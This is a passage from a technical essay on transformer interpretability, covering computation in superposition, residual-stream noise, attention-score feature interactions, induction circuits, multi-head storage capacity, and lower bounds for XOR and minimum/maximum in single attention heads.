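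ANDs are a narrow test case, since a model may also have to compute with quantities. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) proposed a way to fit many small networks that perform arbitrary tasks into one large network, provided that only a few of the small networks are active on any input. According to a notice added in August 2025, some of the mathematics was wrong. The calculation held for one layer, but the errors grew too large over several layers.

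Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, repaired the construction. Suppose there are $T$ small networks with $w$ neurons per layer, and at most $k$ of these networks are active. The large network has $d$ neurons per layer, fewer than the small networks' combined $Tw$. Each neuron of a small network is copied onto several neurons of the large network, and its value is read by averaging over the copies. Two neurons from the same small network never share a neuron of the large network, and two from different small networks share at most one. The assignment changes at random from layer to layer, so that the same networks don't keep interfering with each other.

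At the first layer, the active networks spill some of their signal into the inactive ones, which creates noise of about $\sqrt{kw/d}$. At the second layer, an inactive network has activations of zero, but its weights still process the spilled signal and send it back into the active networks. Since there are far more inactive networks than active ones, this returning noise soon dominates. Without correction, it would grow by a factor of about $\sqrt{Tw/d}$ per layer.

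Linsefors and Bushnaq stop this growth by requiring every small network to ignore small disturbances while it is inactive. Large neurons that serve only inactive networks then stay on the flat part of the ReLU and let nothing through. Noise can still pass through neurons that an active network is using, but there are few of those. At layer $l\ge2$, the noise in an active network is then about

$$\sqrt{(l-1)\,\frac{kTw^2}{d^2}}.$$

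The table applies these formulas to 25,000 small networks of four neurons each, inside a large network with 10,000 neurons per layer. Three of the small networks are active. The table omits constant factors, and the signal has size 1.

| Layer | Noise if inactive networks respond | Noise if they stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 0.33 |

For the noise to stay small on every input, the number of small networks can be at most

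$$T=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{k^2w^2}\right).$$

The small networks then have no more weights in total than the large one, consistent with the limit from counting parameters. The rounding layer corrects the values in active networks, while this method only slows the growth of their errors. However, it allows those values to be any numbers, not just 0 or 1.

The calculation also affects how we should interpret experiments on toy models. The largest errors appear only at the second layer, so a toy model with one layer of computation never has to learn to suppress them.

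### A test with rotations

*Rotations in Superposition* describes a test of this design with weights set by hand. Each small network had to rotate a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle at every layer. A plain rotation passes on small disturbances at full size, which breaks the assumption about inactive networks. The experimenters therefore made each rotation conditional on a yes/no indicator and used the two-neuron corrector to maintain that indicator. Each small network then needed four neurons per layer, and they packed 557 of these networks into one with 1,000 neurons per layer, or 2.2 small-network neurons for every neuron in the large network.

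An error of 1 means that the output is no better than always guessing the average. With one small network active, the typical error stayed below 1 for four of the five rotations. With two or three active, it stayed below 1 for three rotations. The worst error among all 557 networks stayed below 1 for two rotations with one active, for one rotation with two active, and for none with three active.

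The errors also grew faster than the formula predicts. Once the noise in an indicator exceeds ¼, the corrector no longer removes it, and an inactive network starts to switch on. Its neurons let through more noise, which switches on other inactive networks. The post calls this runaway process a seizure.

One of the post's authors wrote in the comments that the theory worked for $T(w/d)^2$ below 0.004. For four-neuron networks and $d=1{,}000$, that limit allows 250 small networks, with 1,000 neurons in total. At this width, the reliable range ends just where superposition begins. If the same threshold held at a width of 10,000, there would be room for ten small neurons per large one, but nobody has tested this.

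The post also speculates about how language models store so many facts if independent computations use this much of the network's capacity. Many facts may not need independent computations. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" both lead to "Paris", so the same neurons could handle both prompts.

*Ping pong computation in superposition* describes a noise-free design for the case where exactly one small network is active. The layer is divided into blocks of neurons, and each pair of blocks belongs to a different small network. The input contains labels for the active network's pair. At every step, a large negative bias silences all the blocks except one of that pair, and the data moves back and forth between the two. A hundred blocks form 4,950 pairs, so the layer can hold many more networks than it has blocks.

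The post argues against tolerating noise because neural networks can greatly amplify small changes in their input, so an asymptotic result that allows noise may hide enormous constants. A commenter pointed out a different weakness in the post's own setup. If the input may contain labels, it could also contain a coded description of the small network's weights, and the large network would only need to be a general-purpose emulator. A capacity theorem therefore has to count the information supplied in the input.

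### The residual stream as shared memory

In these constructions, each layer of the network replaces the previous layer's activations, whereas the layers of a transformer all read from and add to a shared residual stream.

A residual stream makes storage easier, because a feature that no layer touches needs no copying and picks up only the interference from newer features. The yes/no indicators in the rotation test could benefit from this. According to the post, storing them once at the start and copying them forward would prevent seizures in that part of the network, but only if the same networks stay active throughout.

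But errors stay in the memory too. To correct a feature, a layer has to write the difference between the right value and the current one, and to delete a feature it has to write the negative of the feature's vector. Without deletion, active features accumulate and are no longer sparse. If each of 50 layers adds ten, the stream contains 500 by the last layer. Guaranteeing accurate readings on every input would then require about 2,500 times the width needed for ten active features, or 50 times if we accept rare failures.

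Linsefors and Bushnaq say that their result extends to networks with a residual stream, but that the embedding must then differ from the one in the original post, or the errors again grow too large. These constructions leave out normalization, which divides the stream by a measure of its length. With normalization, the reading for one feature shrinks when many others are active, so a fixed cutoff such as ¼ corresponds to different unnormalized readings on different inputs.

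### Does the architecture make features linear?

Everything so far assumes that features lie along fixed directions. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the transformer architecture requires this. Attention heads copy information between positions through fixed matrices, and another fixed matrix, the unembedding, turns the final stream into a score for each possible next token. They prove that any feature decoded through such a linear interface must lie in a subspace that is the same in every context.

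Suppose some vector $b$ gives the right reading $b^\top f$ in every context. Two contexts with the same feature value then have the same reading, so their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to $b$. All the information this reading uses therefore lies along $b$.

The theorem is correct but assumes most of what it is meant to explain. Its definition of a feature requires one linear readout that works in every context, and the architecture doesn't guarantee that such a readout exists. The argument also identifies only a probe vector, which can point in a very different direction from the representation vector.

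Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that a linear output layer puts pressure on the representations it receives to be linear, while a nonlinear one permits other codes. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced the unembedding matrix with a feed-forward network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe for the answer reached only about 20%. The probe also succeeded in runs where the numbers formed a circle in the activations. In the middle of a transformer, though, feed-forward layers also read the activations. A feature that only those layers use is under no more pressure to be linear than the answers were in this experiment. Saurez and colleagues note a similar exception for features that affect only which positions an attention head attends to.

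They also tested whether the activation for a word such as "France" gives the direction for texts that only allude to it, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama 3 8B, the best attention head sorted allusions to six classes of animals with 84% accuracy and sentences expressing six emotions with 52% accuracy. Guessing would give 17% on each task. This is evidence that some directions are shared across contexts, but it doesn't show that the architecture requires them to be shared.

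John Hewitt objects to this style of reasoning more generally in the undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. The stream at a late layer is the sum of all earlier outputs, so it is linear in those outputs. But if we add a vector $v$ at layer 10, the layers after it receive different inputs and respond nonlinearly, so the change in the stream at layer 20 isn't $v$ or any simple function of $v$. Hewitt adds that a network without residual connections is linear in the same trivial sense, with weight 1 on the latest layer's output and 0 on the others. He concludes that results, not the architecture, must justify methods such as adding a vector to steer a model.

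The note explicitly leaves the linear representation hypothesis and superposition aside, so it doesn't contradict the constructions above. They use the addition only for storage and reading, where it helps because if later layers add $\Delta$ to the stream, a probe's reading changes by exactly $b^\top\Delta$. Hewitt rules out using the same addition to predict what later layers will compute, and this applies to errors as well as steering vectors. A small error disappears where a later layer's response is flat and grows where it is steep, so a proof about depth has to examine the nonlinear steps one by one.

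### Features spread over several layers

The constructions also assign each step of a computation to particular layers. Bushnaq and Mendel point out that a trained network needn't do this. The large neurons that stand in for one small neuron could be in several different layers, each adding part of the result to the stream. A single layer would then contain many half-computed values that are hard to interpret. Bushnaq and Mendel suggest calling this cross-layer superposition.

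The parameter-counting limit still applies to such a network, because it covers all the weights together. Fifty feed-forward layers with 40,000 neurons each, on a stream of 10,000 dimensions, have 320 billion bits at 8 bits per weight, which is enough to specify at most on the order of ten billion ANDs. But this limit ignores interference. While a feature that takes three layers to compute is unfinished, its partial values are in the stream and count toward the $k$ active features that every other reading has to tolerate. A sharper bound would have to relate the number of features to the width, the depth and the amount of partial values in the stream. No such bound seems to have been published. Shi and colleagues discuss superposition across layers in the part of their survey on methods for finding features, not in the part on theory.

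## How an attention head combines features from two positions

The feed-forward constructions combine features at the same position. An attention head compares the features at two positions to determine how much to copy from one to the other, and this comparison is itself a computation.

### The score as a sum over pairs of features

Let $z^{(t)}$ be the feature values at the current position $t$ and $z^{(s)}$ those at an earlier position $s$, so that the two streams are $f_t=Az^{(t)}$ and $f_s=Az^{(s)}$. The head's score for these positions is

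$$f_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K f_s=\sum_{i,j} z_i^{(t)}\,z_j^{(s)}\,G_{ij},\qquad G=A^\top W_Q^\top W_K A.$$

The matrix $G$ is a table with one row and one column per feature. Its entry $G_{ij}$ is the amount that feature $i$ here and feature $j$ there add to the score when both have the value 1. (Models also divide the score by a constant, which we can absorb into $W_Q$.)

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out the same double sum for features from a sparse autoencoder, with extra terms for the constants in the activations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) subtracts the average activation first, which splits each score into four parts. One part depends only on the earlier position and shows which words the head attends to regardless of the current word. Another depends only on the current position. If the average is the same everywhere, this part adds the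 same amount to every score and doesn't affect the attention pattern. The other two parts are a constant and the sum over specific pairs of features. In the paper's example, one pair interacts much more strongly than any other.

Some scores are more complicated. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that positive and negative pairs of features can offset each other. For instance, a head at "then" might attend to "If" unless a second pair lowers the score because the "If" is too far back. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposes the weight matrices instead of the activations, and also expresses the score as a sum over pairs.

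The rank of $G$ is at most $d_h$, the number of dimensions in the head's queries and keys, which is often 64 or 128. For a million features, the table has a trillion entries. In a stream of 10,000 dimensions, a head with $d_h=128$ has only 2.56 million weights to determine all these entries, so they can't vary independently.

### Testing for a match

One useful table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The score is then the number of features the two positions share. If each position has a single word feature, the score is 1 when the words match and 0 otherwise.

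A linear probe at one position can't test for a match, because it has no access to the other position. A linear readout $g$ of both positions together can't do it either. Its contributions add up, so

$$g(\text{Michael, Michael})+g(\text{Jordan, Jordan})=g(\text{Michael, Jordan})+g(\text{Jordan, Michael}).$$

The correct values add up to 2 on the left and 0 on the right, so at least one reading is off by ½ or more. No cutoff separates the matches from the mismatches, although a cutoff was enough to detect an AND. The attention score can separate them because it multiplies feature values.

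The multiplication also produces more interference. With $k$ active features at each position, an attention score has up to $k^2$ terms, of which perhaps one is intended. If each unwanted pair contributes at most $\mu$, the total interference can reach about $k^2\mu$, compared with $k\mu$ for a linear probe.

This can be a problem when a narrow head tries to compare all features, but such a head can reliably test one family of features, even in a crowded stream. Suppose the head compares all features by projecting both streams onto the same 128 random dimensions. If we scale a match to 1, each unwanted pair contributes about $1/\sqrt{128}\approx0.09$, with a random sign. With 32 active features at each position, there are about a thousand such pairs, which typically add up to 2.8 and hide the match. Now suppose the head reads only the subspace spanned by 128 names whose directions are perpendicular.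 In a stream of 10,000 dimensions, features outside this family have only small components in this subspace. With one name and 31 other features at each position, the unwanted pairs typically add up to only 0.09.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) trained single heads on a task of this kind. Each of 16 positions held two hidden variables and a label. A separate selector vector held the same two variables as one of the positions, but along different directions. The head had to find that position and output its label. When $d_h$ was at least the total number of coordinates in the two variables, the table was close to diagonal, so each coordinate interacted mainly with its counterpart. With fewer dimensions, entries off the diagonal became large too, which means the head was using superposition. Accuracy was still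 99% in most settings. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is possible because the softmax, which turns scores into weights, gives nearly all the weight to the largest score.

To find these subspaces without knowing $A$, they average the product of query and key vectors over matching pairs, subtract the average over mismatched pairs, and break the difference into its main directions. They also applied the method to two language models. The method requires the researcher to name the feature in advance. In the small heads, it recovered the right number of dimensions only when there was no superposition.

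### A linear map that depends on the input

With $P_{ts}$ for the weight that position $t$ gives to position $s$ and $M=W_OW_V$, the head's output is

$$\sum_s P_{ts}\,MAz^{(s)}=\sum_j\Big(\sum_s P_{ts}\,z_j^{(s)}\Big)Ma_j.$$

For fixed attention weights, this already has the form of a linear representation. The vector for feature $j$ is $Ma_j$, and its value is a weighted average over positions. Elhage and colleagues fix the weights by running a model twice. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second uses the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. In a transformer without feed-forward layers, the next-word scores in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, if we set normalization aside.

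The next layer can use the output as a linear representation under three conditions.

The first is a sharp pattern. If one position's score exceeds every other score by at least $\Delta$, and there are $\ell$ positions, that position gets a weight of at least

$$\frac{1}{1+(\ell-1)e^{-\Delta}}.$$

For a position to get an attention weight of 0.99, its score must exceed the others by 11.5 when there are 1,000 positions and by 16.1 when there are 100,000. The head then copies yes/no features with an error of at most 0.01. If two positions match equally well and only one has the feature, the head copies a value of ½, and the next layer can't determine whether the feature is present.

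The second condition is that interference is bounded. Suppose a match adds $S$ to a score and interference changes any score by at most $S/4$. The gap between a matching score and a non-matching one is then at least $S/2$, and weights large enough to make $S=23$ give a sharp attention pattern over 1,000 positions. The softmax therefore removes most of the effect of interference on where the head copies from, but it does not reduce errors in what the head copies, because $M$ carries them along with the features.

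The third condition is that the vectors $Ma_j$ stay apart from one another and from the vectors already in the stream.

A head's attention weights must add up to one even when nothing matches. Elhage and colleagues observed heads that then attend to the first token, whose value vector (what the head would copy) is small. A default position like this also lets a head compute an AND on its own. Suppose a head at "Jordan" gives an earlier "Michael" a score of 20, a default position with a zero value vector always gets 10, and all other pairs get 0. The weight on "Michael" is then almost exactly 1 if the current word is "Jordan" and almost 0 otherwise, so the head writes $Ma_{\text{Michael}}$ only when both words are present. The AND is a new feature, because a linear readout of the two words would be off by at least ¼.

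However, the vector the head writes depends only on the position it copies from. If the head also attends from "Phelps" to "Michael", it writes the same vector as before, and a later layer has to distinguish which pair occurred. Elhage and colleagues found this limitation in trained one-layer models. A head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also has to raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

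### Keeping track of which feature belongs where

Feature vectors have the same sum in any order. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a duck on a capybara and a capybara on a duck. If the network represents each scene as the duck vector plus the capybara vector, the two representations are identical, which is called the binding problem. It would arise for names if a head copied the previous word with $M$ equal to the identity, since the second position would hold $a_{\text{Michael}}+a_{\text{Jordan}}$ for both "Michael Jordan" and "Jordan Michael".

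A different $M$ solves it. The stream then holds

$$f_t+Mf_s,$$

and if $M$ is a random rotation, $Ma_{\text{Michael}}$ is nearly perpendicular to $a_{\text{Michael}}$. The probe $b$ reads a feature of the current word, and the probe $Mb$ reads the same feature of the copied word. Wattenberg and Viégas describe such matrices as slots, which can themselves be in superposition with no clean boundary between them.

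They add that real heads only resemble this scheme. A head's $M$ needn't be far from the identity or nearly perpendicular to the matrices of other heads. Its rank is also at most the width of the head, so a head with 128 dimensions can't rotate the whole stream and can mark the role of only some features. Vompa's formula for random directions, with an error of ½ and one fixed set of active features, gives a rough estimate of how many. By that formula, 128 dimensions are enough to copy one active feature out of about 44,000. If two are active at once, the formula covers only about 15 features, and the head can copy more by using up to 128 perpendicular directions.

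Marking roles gives each copied feature a second direction and puts more active features in the stream. The second effect increases the sufficient width far more. The table starts from a million features with five active, an error of ½ and a failure probability of 0.01, and uses the earlier formulas for sufficient width.

| Stream contents | Width for every input | Width for one fixed set, 99% of draws |
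|---|---|---|
| 1 million directions, 5 active | 6,450 | 765 |
| 2 million directions, 5 active | 6,720 | 790 |
| 2 million directions, 10 active | 26,900 | 1,580 |

A head that copies one relevant feature instead of all five avoids most of the cost.

Copied directions also complicate the search for features. A sparse autoencoder would probably list $a_j$ and its copy $Ma_j$ as two features, although both stand for the same concept. Wattenberg and Viégas call such copies echo features. They hypothesize that echoes could explain why the best direction for predicting a model's behavior sometimes differs from the best direction for changing it. For example, if a layer copies toxicity from the previous word, a probe might detect toxic text along $Ma_{\text{toxic}}$ while the next word depends more on $a_{\text{toxic}}$, so removing only the copy would have little effect.

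Another solution avoids copying the features. Two positions can carry a shared identifier, a vector used only for matching. A later head at one position finds the other by comparing identifiers, which takes a few dimensions of $G$, and reads the features there. Wattenberg and Viégas cite evidence from 2023 that some transformers do this. Identifiers are a problem for feature-based accounts because they may be effectively random from one text to the next. In that case, no fixed direction has a stable meaning, and a probe trained on many texts may fail to detect them.

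### The induction circuit in feature notation

After "Michael Jordan and Michael", a good guess for the next word is "Jordan", because "Jordan" followed "Michael" earlier. Elhage and colleagues found that two attention layers can produce this prediction with what they call an induction head.

The head in the first layer attends to the previous position and copies the word there with a matrix $M_1$. Each stream then holds two words, the current one and a marked copy of the one before:

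$$f_t=Az^{(t)}+M_1Az^{(t-1)}.$$

Now let $W=W_Q^\top W_K$ belong to a head in the second layer. Each of the two streams in its score is a sum of two parts, so the score is a sum of four terms.

| Part of the score | What it compares | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| $z^{(t)\top}(A^\top WA)\,z^{(s)}$ | the word here with the word there | none |
| $z^{(t)\top}(A^\top WM_1A)\,z^{(s-1)}$ | the word here with the word before that one | key |
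| $z^{(t-1)\top}(A^\top M_1^\top WA)\,z^{(s)}$ | the word before this one with the word there | query |
| $z^{(t-1)\top}(A^\top M_1^\top WM_1A)\,z^{(s-1)}$ | the two preceding words | query and key |

Induction requires the second table to be close to the identity and the other three to be close to zero. If $M_1$ were a full random rotation, $W=M_1^\top$ would achieve this, because $WM_1$ would be the identity and the other products would still be random rotations. Real heads have too few dimensions for that and can use only a subspace.

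The next table gives the scores from the final "Michael" in the ideal case. The last column gives the scores if both $M_1$ and $W$ were the identity, so that nothing marked the copied words.

| Position | Word | Copied previous word | Score with marking | Score without marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Michael | none | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Jordan | Michael | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | and | Jordan | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Michael | and | 0 | 2 |

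With marking, only "Jordan" scores above zero, and larger weights concentrate the head's attention on it. The head then uses its own matrix $M_2$ to copy "Jordan" along a direction that raises the probability of "Jordan" as the next word. Without marking, the current position gets the highest score, and the circuit fails.

The same circuit works for any word that the two heads can copy and match. Elhage and colleagues tested this on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help, and the heads still found the right positions. Some models match on more than one word by combining the previous-token head with a head that attends further back.

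Composition can also affect what the second head copies. The stream at "Jordan" contains $M_1a_{\text{Michael}}$, so the second head also writes $M_2M_1a_{\text{Michael}}$, which is called value composition. Together, the two heads act like a single head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its matrix is $M_2M_1$, and its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns. The number of such pairs grows with the square of the number of layers. Virtual heads contributed little to the predictions of their two-layer model, but Elhage and colleagues expected these heads to be more important in larger models.

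A proof has to track errors differently depending on how two attention heads compose. With the attention patterns fixed, value composition applies one linear map after another, so errors from the first head pass through linearly. Key and query composition change the second head's attention pattern, so errors from the first head enter a product of the residual streams at two positions and then a softmax.

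### Measuring how strongly two heads compose

In a trained model, one would like to know from the weights which heads work together. For key composition, Elhage and colleagues proposed

$$\frac{\lVert WM_1\rVert_F}{\lVert W\rVert_F\,\lVert M_1\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The value is 0 if the second head's keys read nothing that the first head writes, and it can't exceed 1. They subtracted the average for random matrices of the same shape.

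The scale is hard to interpret because two heads that communicate one feature perfectly can score lower than two unrelated random heads. Suppose two heads with 64 dimensions in a stream of 768 each read and write all their dimensions with equal strength. If the second head reads exactly the subspace that the first one writes, the measure is only $1/8=0.125$. For random subspaces it is about 0.036. If the two subspaces share only one direction and are otherwise perpendicular, it is $1/64\approx0.016$.

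Dividing by the largest norm that $WM_1$ could have, given the strengths of the two matrices, would raise the score for perfect overlap to 1. The single shared direction would then score 0.125 and random subspaces 0.29, so the order would stay the same.

A norm of the weights counts every direction, even those that no feature uses. The table $A^\top WM_1A$ is more informative because it shows which features interact, but computing it requires knowing $A$. Neither quantity accounts for where the heads attend. Even when two heads have well-matched weights, the first passes nothing useful to the second on a text where it copies from the wrong position. Feed-forward layers between the heads can also change what the second head receives.

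According to a later correction, the paper's code also computed this measure incorrectly, because it rearranged the matrices in a way that is valid for eigenvalues but not for this norm. The faulty version responded strongly to induction and hid other composition. In the corrected figure, the previous-token head still feeds the induction heads, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

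Elhage and colleagues also used eigenvalues to test whether a matrix copies words or matches them. A matrix that maps each word to itself has positive eigenvalues, and so did the relevant matrices of all their induction heads. But positive eigenvalues don't guarantee copying, as they acknowledge. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&4\\-1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

has 1 as its only eigenvalue, yet the first word lowers its own score.

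### Why many small heads can store more relations

An induction head applies one rule to all words. Other heads need to store particular relations, such as the one between "Jordan" and "Michael", each as an entry in $G$. In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) works out how many such relations one attention layer can hold.

In Adler's model, each position holds one of $m$ items, stored as a random unit vector in $d$ dimensions. The layer has to give every related pair a score above a cutoff and every unrelated pair a score below it. The aim is to do this with the smallest total key dimension, which is the number of heads times $d_h$. Adler combines the heads by taking the largest of their scores. Adding the scores would make separate heads pointless, because a sum of several low-rank tables is the table of one wider head.

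Suppose each item is related to exactly one other. Adler's construction gives every item a signature of $d_h$ random signs. An item's key is its own signature, and its query is the signature of the item it is related to. A related pair then scores $d_h$, while an unrelated pair's score is only about $\sqrt{d_h}$ in size.

The difficulty is that the items overlap in the stream. When a head reads one item, it also picks up every other item it serves, at a strength of about $1/\sqrt d$. This happens in both the query and the key. For a head that serves $B$ items, the score therefore contains about $B^2$ unwanted pairs, each reduced by a factor of about $1/d$. With random signs, they add up to about

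$$\frac Bd\sqrt{d_h\log m},$$

including a factor that covers the worst of all the pairs. Keeping this well below $d_h$ requires $d_h$ to grow as $(B/d)^2\log m$.

| Design | Items per head | Dimensions per head | Total key dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head | $m$ | $(m/d)^2\log m$ | $(m/d)^2\log m$ |
| $m/d$ heads | $d$ | $\log m$ | $(m/d)\log m$ |

The entries leave out constant factors. With eight times as many items as dimensions, splitting the work among eight heads cuts the total by a factor of eight, because smaller groups of items produce less interference. Attending to several places at once does not contribute to the reduction, since each item has only one partner.

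With a softmax in each head, the total rises to order $(m/d)\log^2m$, because the matching position's score must be high enough to outweigh all the other positions combined. The context must also be long compared with the number of heads. A head without a match spreads its weight over all positions, and in a short context many such heads together could push an unrelated pair over the cutoff.

A counting argument shows that the many-head design is close to the best possible. To store any choice of $m'$ relations, the total key dimension must be at least of order

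$$\frac{m'}{d}\log\frac{m^2}{m'},$$

however many heads share it. With 8-bit weights, a stream of 10,000 dimensions and an equal total key dimension, the query and key matrices hold 1.6 billion bits. That is enough to specify at most about 110 million relations among a million items.

Adler is careful to say that the single-head figure applies to this construction and not to every possible head. A head as wide as the stream can in fact do much better. Let $x_i$ be the vector for item $i$ and $x_{\pi(i)}$ the vector for its partner, and set

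$$W_Q^\top W_K=\sum_i x_i\,x_{\pi(i)}^\top.$$

A related pair then scores about 1, and the interference is about $\sqrt m/d$, which stays small until $m$ gets close to $d^2$. Up to constants and logarithms, many small heads with the same total key dimension can handle the same number of relations. It is not known how many the best single head narrower than the stream can handle. For many more than $d^2$ relations, one head isn't enough at fixed precision, because its table depends on a $d\times d$ matrix no matter how wide the head is.

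Adler's experiments agree with the predicted rate. In layers trained on 64 to 512 items in 16 to 64 dimensions, the smallest total key dimension that gave nearly perfect results grew in proportion to $m\log m/d$ ($R^2=0.944$). The best number of heads rose roughly with $m/d$, and the heads at this threshold had between 5 and 24 dimensions. Part of the advantage of multiple heads in these runs comes from the rank limit. For 512 items in 16 dimensions, the fitted rate gives a total key dimension well over 100, but a single head's table has rank at most 16.

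A more realistic test used a full transformer layer with fixed 768-dimensional token vectors from GPT-2. Each of 16 positions held the sum of the vectors for two tokens out of 6,144. Given a query token, the layer had to recall its partner from training, find the position that contained the partner, and output the other token there. With a total key dimension of 512, layers with several heads came close to perfect accuracy. Single heads with 256 or more dimensions either failed completely or stopped at about 81%. The complete failures suggest that training was part of the problem, so the experiment can't show how much a single head could store with better weights. With a total key dimension of only 64, however, eight heads of eight dimensions each did worse than fewer, wider heads.

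## Which computations need more heads or more layers

The induction circuit uses two attention layers, but only a lower bound can show that no choice of weights would let one layer compute the same function.

Most lower bounds for attention concern a single attention layer followed by a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the layer's outputs with a cutoff. These bounds are therefore about which features attention alone can make linearly separable. Separability is the weakest definition that Hänni and colleagues compare, so a lower bound for it also rules out any probe with an error below ½. The matching constructions guarantee less, because the weighted sum only has to fall on the correct side of the cutoff, by any margin.

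### XOR of two bits

Suppose two tokens each hold a bit, and a model must compute their XOR at a third token. The XOR is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they agree. Viswanathan (2026) proved in *How many attention heads do you need to do XOR* that one attention head at the third token can't make the XOR linearly separable, whatever the head's dimension, but two heads can.

Suppose the head gives a "1" token nine times the weight of a "0" token, which requires a score difference of about 2.2. It copies the number 1 from each "1" token and 0 from each "0" token, and we ignore the weight that the third token gives itself. The output is then 0 for the bits (0,0), 0.9 for (0,1) and (1,0), and 1 for (1,1). A cutoff at 0.5 gives OR and a cutoff at 0.95 gives AND, but no cutoff gives XOR, which would need 0.9 on one side and both 0 and 1 on the other. More dimensions don't help, because the output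 for mixed bits is always a weighted average of the outputs for (0,0) and (1,1), and so lies on the segment between them.

Positional information lets the head treat (0,1) and (1,0) differently, and their outputs can then leave that segment. Write each output as $N/D$, where $D$ is the sum of the attention weights before normalization and $N$ is the sum of the copied vectors with those weights. Both are sums of one term per token, so

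$$N_{00}+N_{11}=N_{01}+N_{10},\qquad D_{00}+D_{11}=D_{01}+D_{10}.$$

The point $(N_{00}+N_{11})/(D_{00}+D_{11})$ lies both on the segment between the two equal-bit outputs and on the segment between the two mixed-bit outputs. Because the segments share this point, no hyperplane can separate the equal-bit outputs from the mixed-bit ones.

Viswanathan's two heads detect zeros and ones. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (Hsu and Xu, 2026) describes XOR as a linear function of OR and AND, which suggests a slightly different pair of heads. The first head below is the head from the example, and the second gives "0" tokens nine times the weight of "1" tokens.

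| Bits | First head (near OR) | Second head (near AND) | 1.25 × (first − second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is exactly the XOR.

A single head that weights both kinds of token equally outputs 0, ½ or 1, so a cutoff at ¼ separates OR and one at ¾ separates AND. But no single head of this kind makes both readable with an error below ¼. If it did, subtracting the AND reading from the OR reading would give XOR with an error below ½, and a cutoff at ½ would separate XOR, which is impossible with a single head of this kind.

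The theorem doesn't limit a whole transformer layer. The head's output $u$ is 0, ½ or 1, and $2u-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u-\tfrac12)$ equals the XOR, so one neuron in the following feed-forward layer can replace the second head.

The limit also depends on the position where the model gives its answer. The third token is the same on every input, so its query is fixed. At the second bit's position, the query depends on that bit, so a head there can attend to the first bit only when the two bits differ, and otherwise to a default position with nothing to copy. If the head copies the same vector from a 0 as from a 1, it computes the XOR on its own. Hsu and Xu recount a similar case, in which one token indicates which of two words to copy. A single head can't do this at a separate, fixed token, but that impossibility no longer holds if the model answers at the token that indicates which word to copy.

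### Minimum and maximum of a list

Hsu and Xu also prove a limit that depends on the size of the head. The input is a list of $n$ whole numbers from 1 to $r$, and the query is again fixed. One linear classifier has to identify the smallest number in the list from the head's output, and another has to identify the largest.

Let the head copy vectors with $d_h$ entries, stored to $p$ binary places, and of length at most $s$. If one head supports both classifiers, then

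$$d_h\,(1+p+\log_2 s)\ \ge\ \min\left\{\big\lfloor 1+\sqrt{r-1}\big\rfloor,\ \big\lfloor \tfrac{n-1}{2}\big\rfloor\right\}.$$

The left side is roughly the number of bits in one copied vector. Two heads, one for each task, need only about $8\ln r$ dimensions each, using vectors with entries of $+1$ and $-1$.

| Numbers up to | List length | One head needs at least | Two heads use in total |
|---|---|---|---|
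| 1 million | 2,001 | 1,000 bits | 980 bits |
| 100 million | 20,001 | 10,000 bits | 1,360 bits |
| 10 billion | 200,001 | 100,000 bits | 1,760 bits |

The gap is exponential, but it appears only for large inputs. A head with 128 dimensions and 16 bits per entry has 2,048 bits, and the theorem rules out such a head only for lists of more than about 4,000 numbers drawn from more than about 4 million values.

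The proof depends on which numbers get more attention. Finding the minimum is easy if small numbers get much more weight than large ones, and finding the maximum is easy if large numbers get much more. The Erdős–Szekeres theorem rules out an irregular assignment of weights that would serve both. It states that any sequence of $(q-1)^2+1$ numbers contains $q$ numbers, not necessarily next to each other, that only rise or only fall. For example, any ten numbers contain four like this. Among the numbers from 1 to $r$, there is therefore a group of about $\sqrt r$ whose attention weights only rise or only fall as the numbers get larger.

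Suppose the attention weights rise with the number, and the group includes 3 and 8. The minimum classifier must detect a single 3 among $n-1$ copies of 8, each of which gets at least as much attention as the 3. So there must be a direction that gives a reading of 1 on the vector for 3 and a reading below $1/(n-1)$ in absolute value on the vector for every larger number in the group, including 8. Every number in the group except the largest needs such a probe. If the weights fall instead, the same problem arises for the maximum classifier.

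Eliminating interference would require these vectors to be linearly independent, so the head would need as many dimensions as the group has numbers. Random directions don't need fewer dimensions, because overlaps as small as $1/(n-1)$ take on the order of $n^2$ dimensions. The remaining option is to give the vectors very large or very precise entries. Hsu and Xu show that every vector that doesn't add a dimension must at least double a certain volume. The length and precision of the vectors limit this volume, so it can double only a limited number of times.

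The theorem covers only linear classifiers. Hsu and Xu don't know whether a nonlinear readout could avoid the limit without a much larger head.

### Parity and the degree of a polynomial

Parity extends XOR to $n$ bits and equals 1 when the number of ones is odd. The number of heads matters for computing parity, however large each head is.

Since a bit $x$ is either 0 or 1, its attention weight before normalization is

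$$e^{\kappa+ax}=e^{\kappa}\big(1+(e^a-1)x\big),$$

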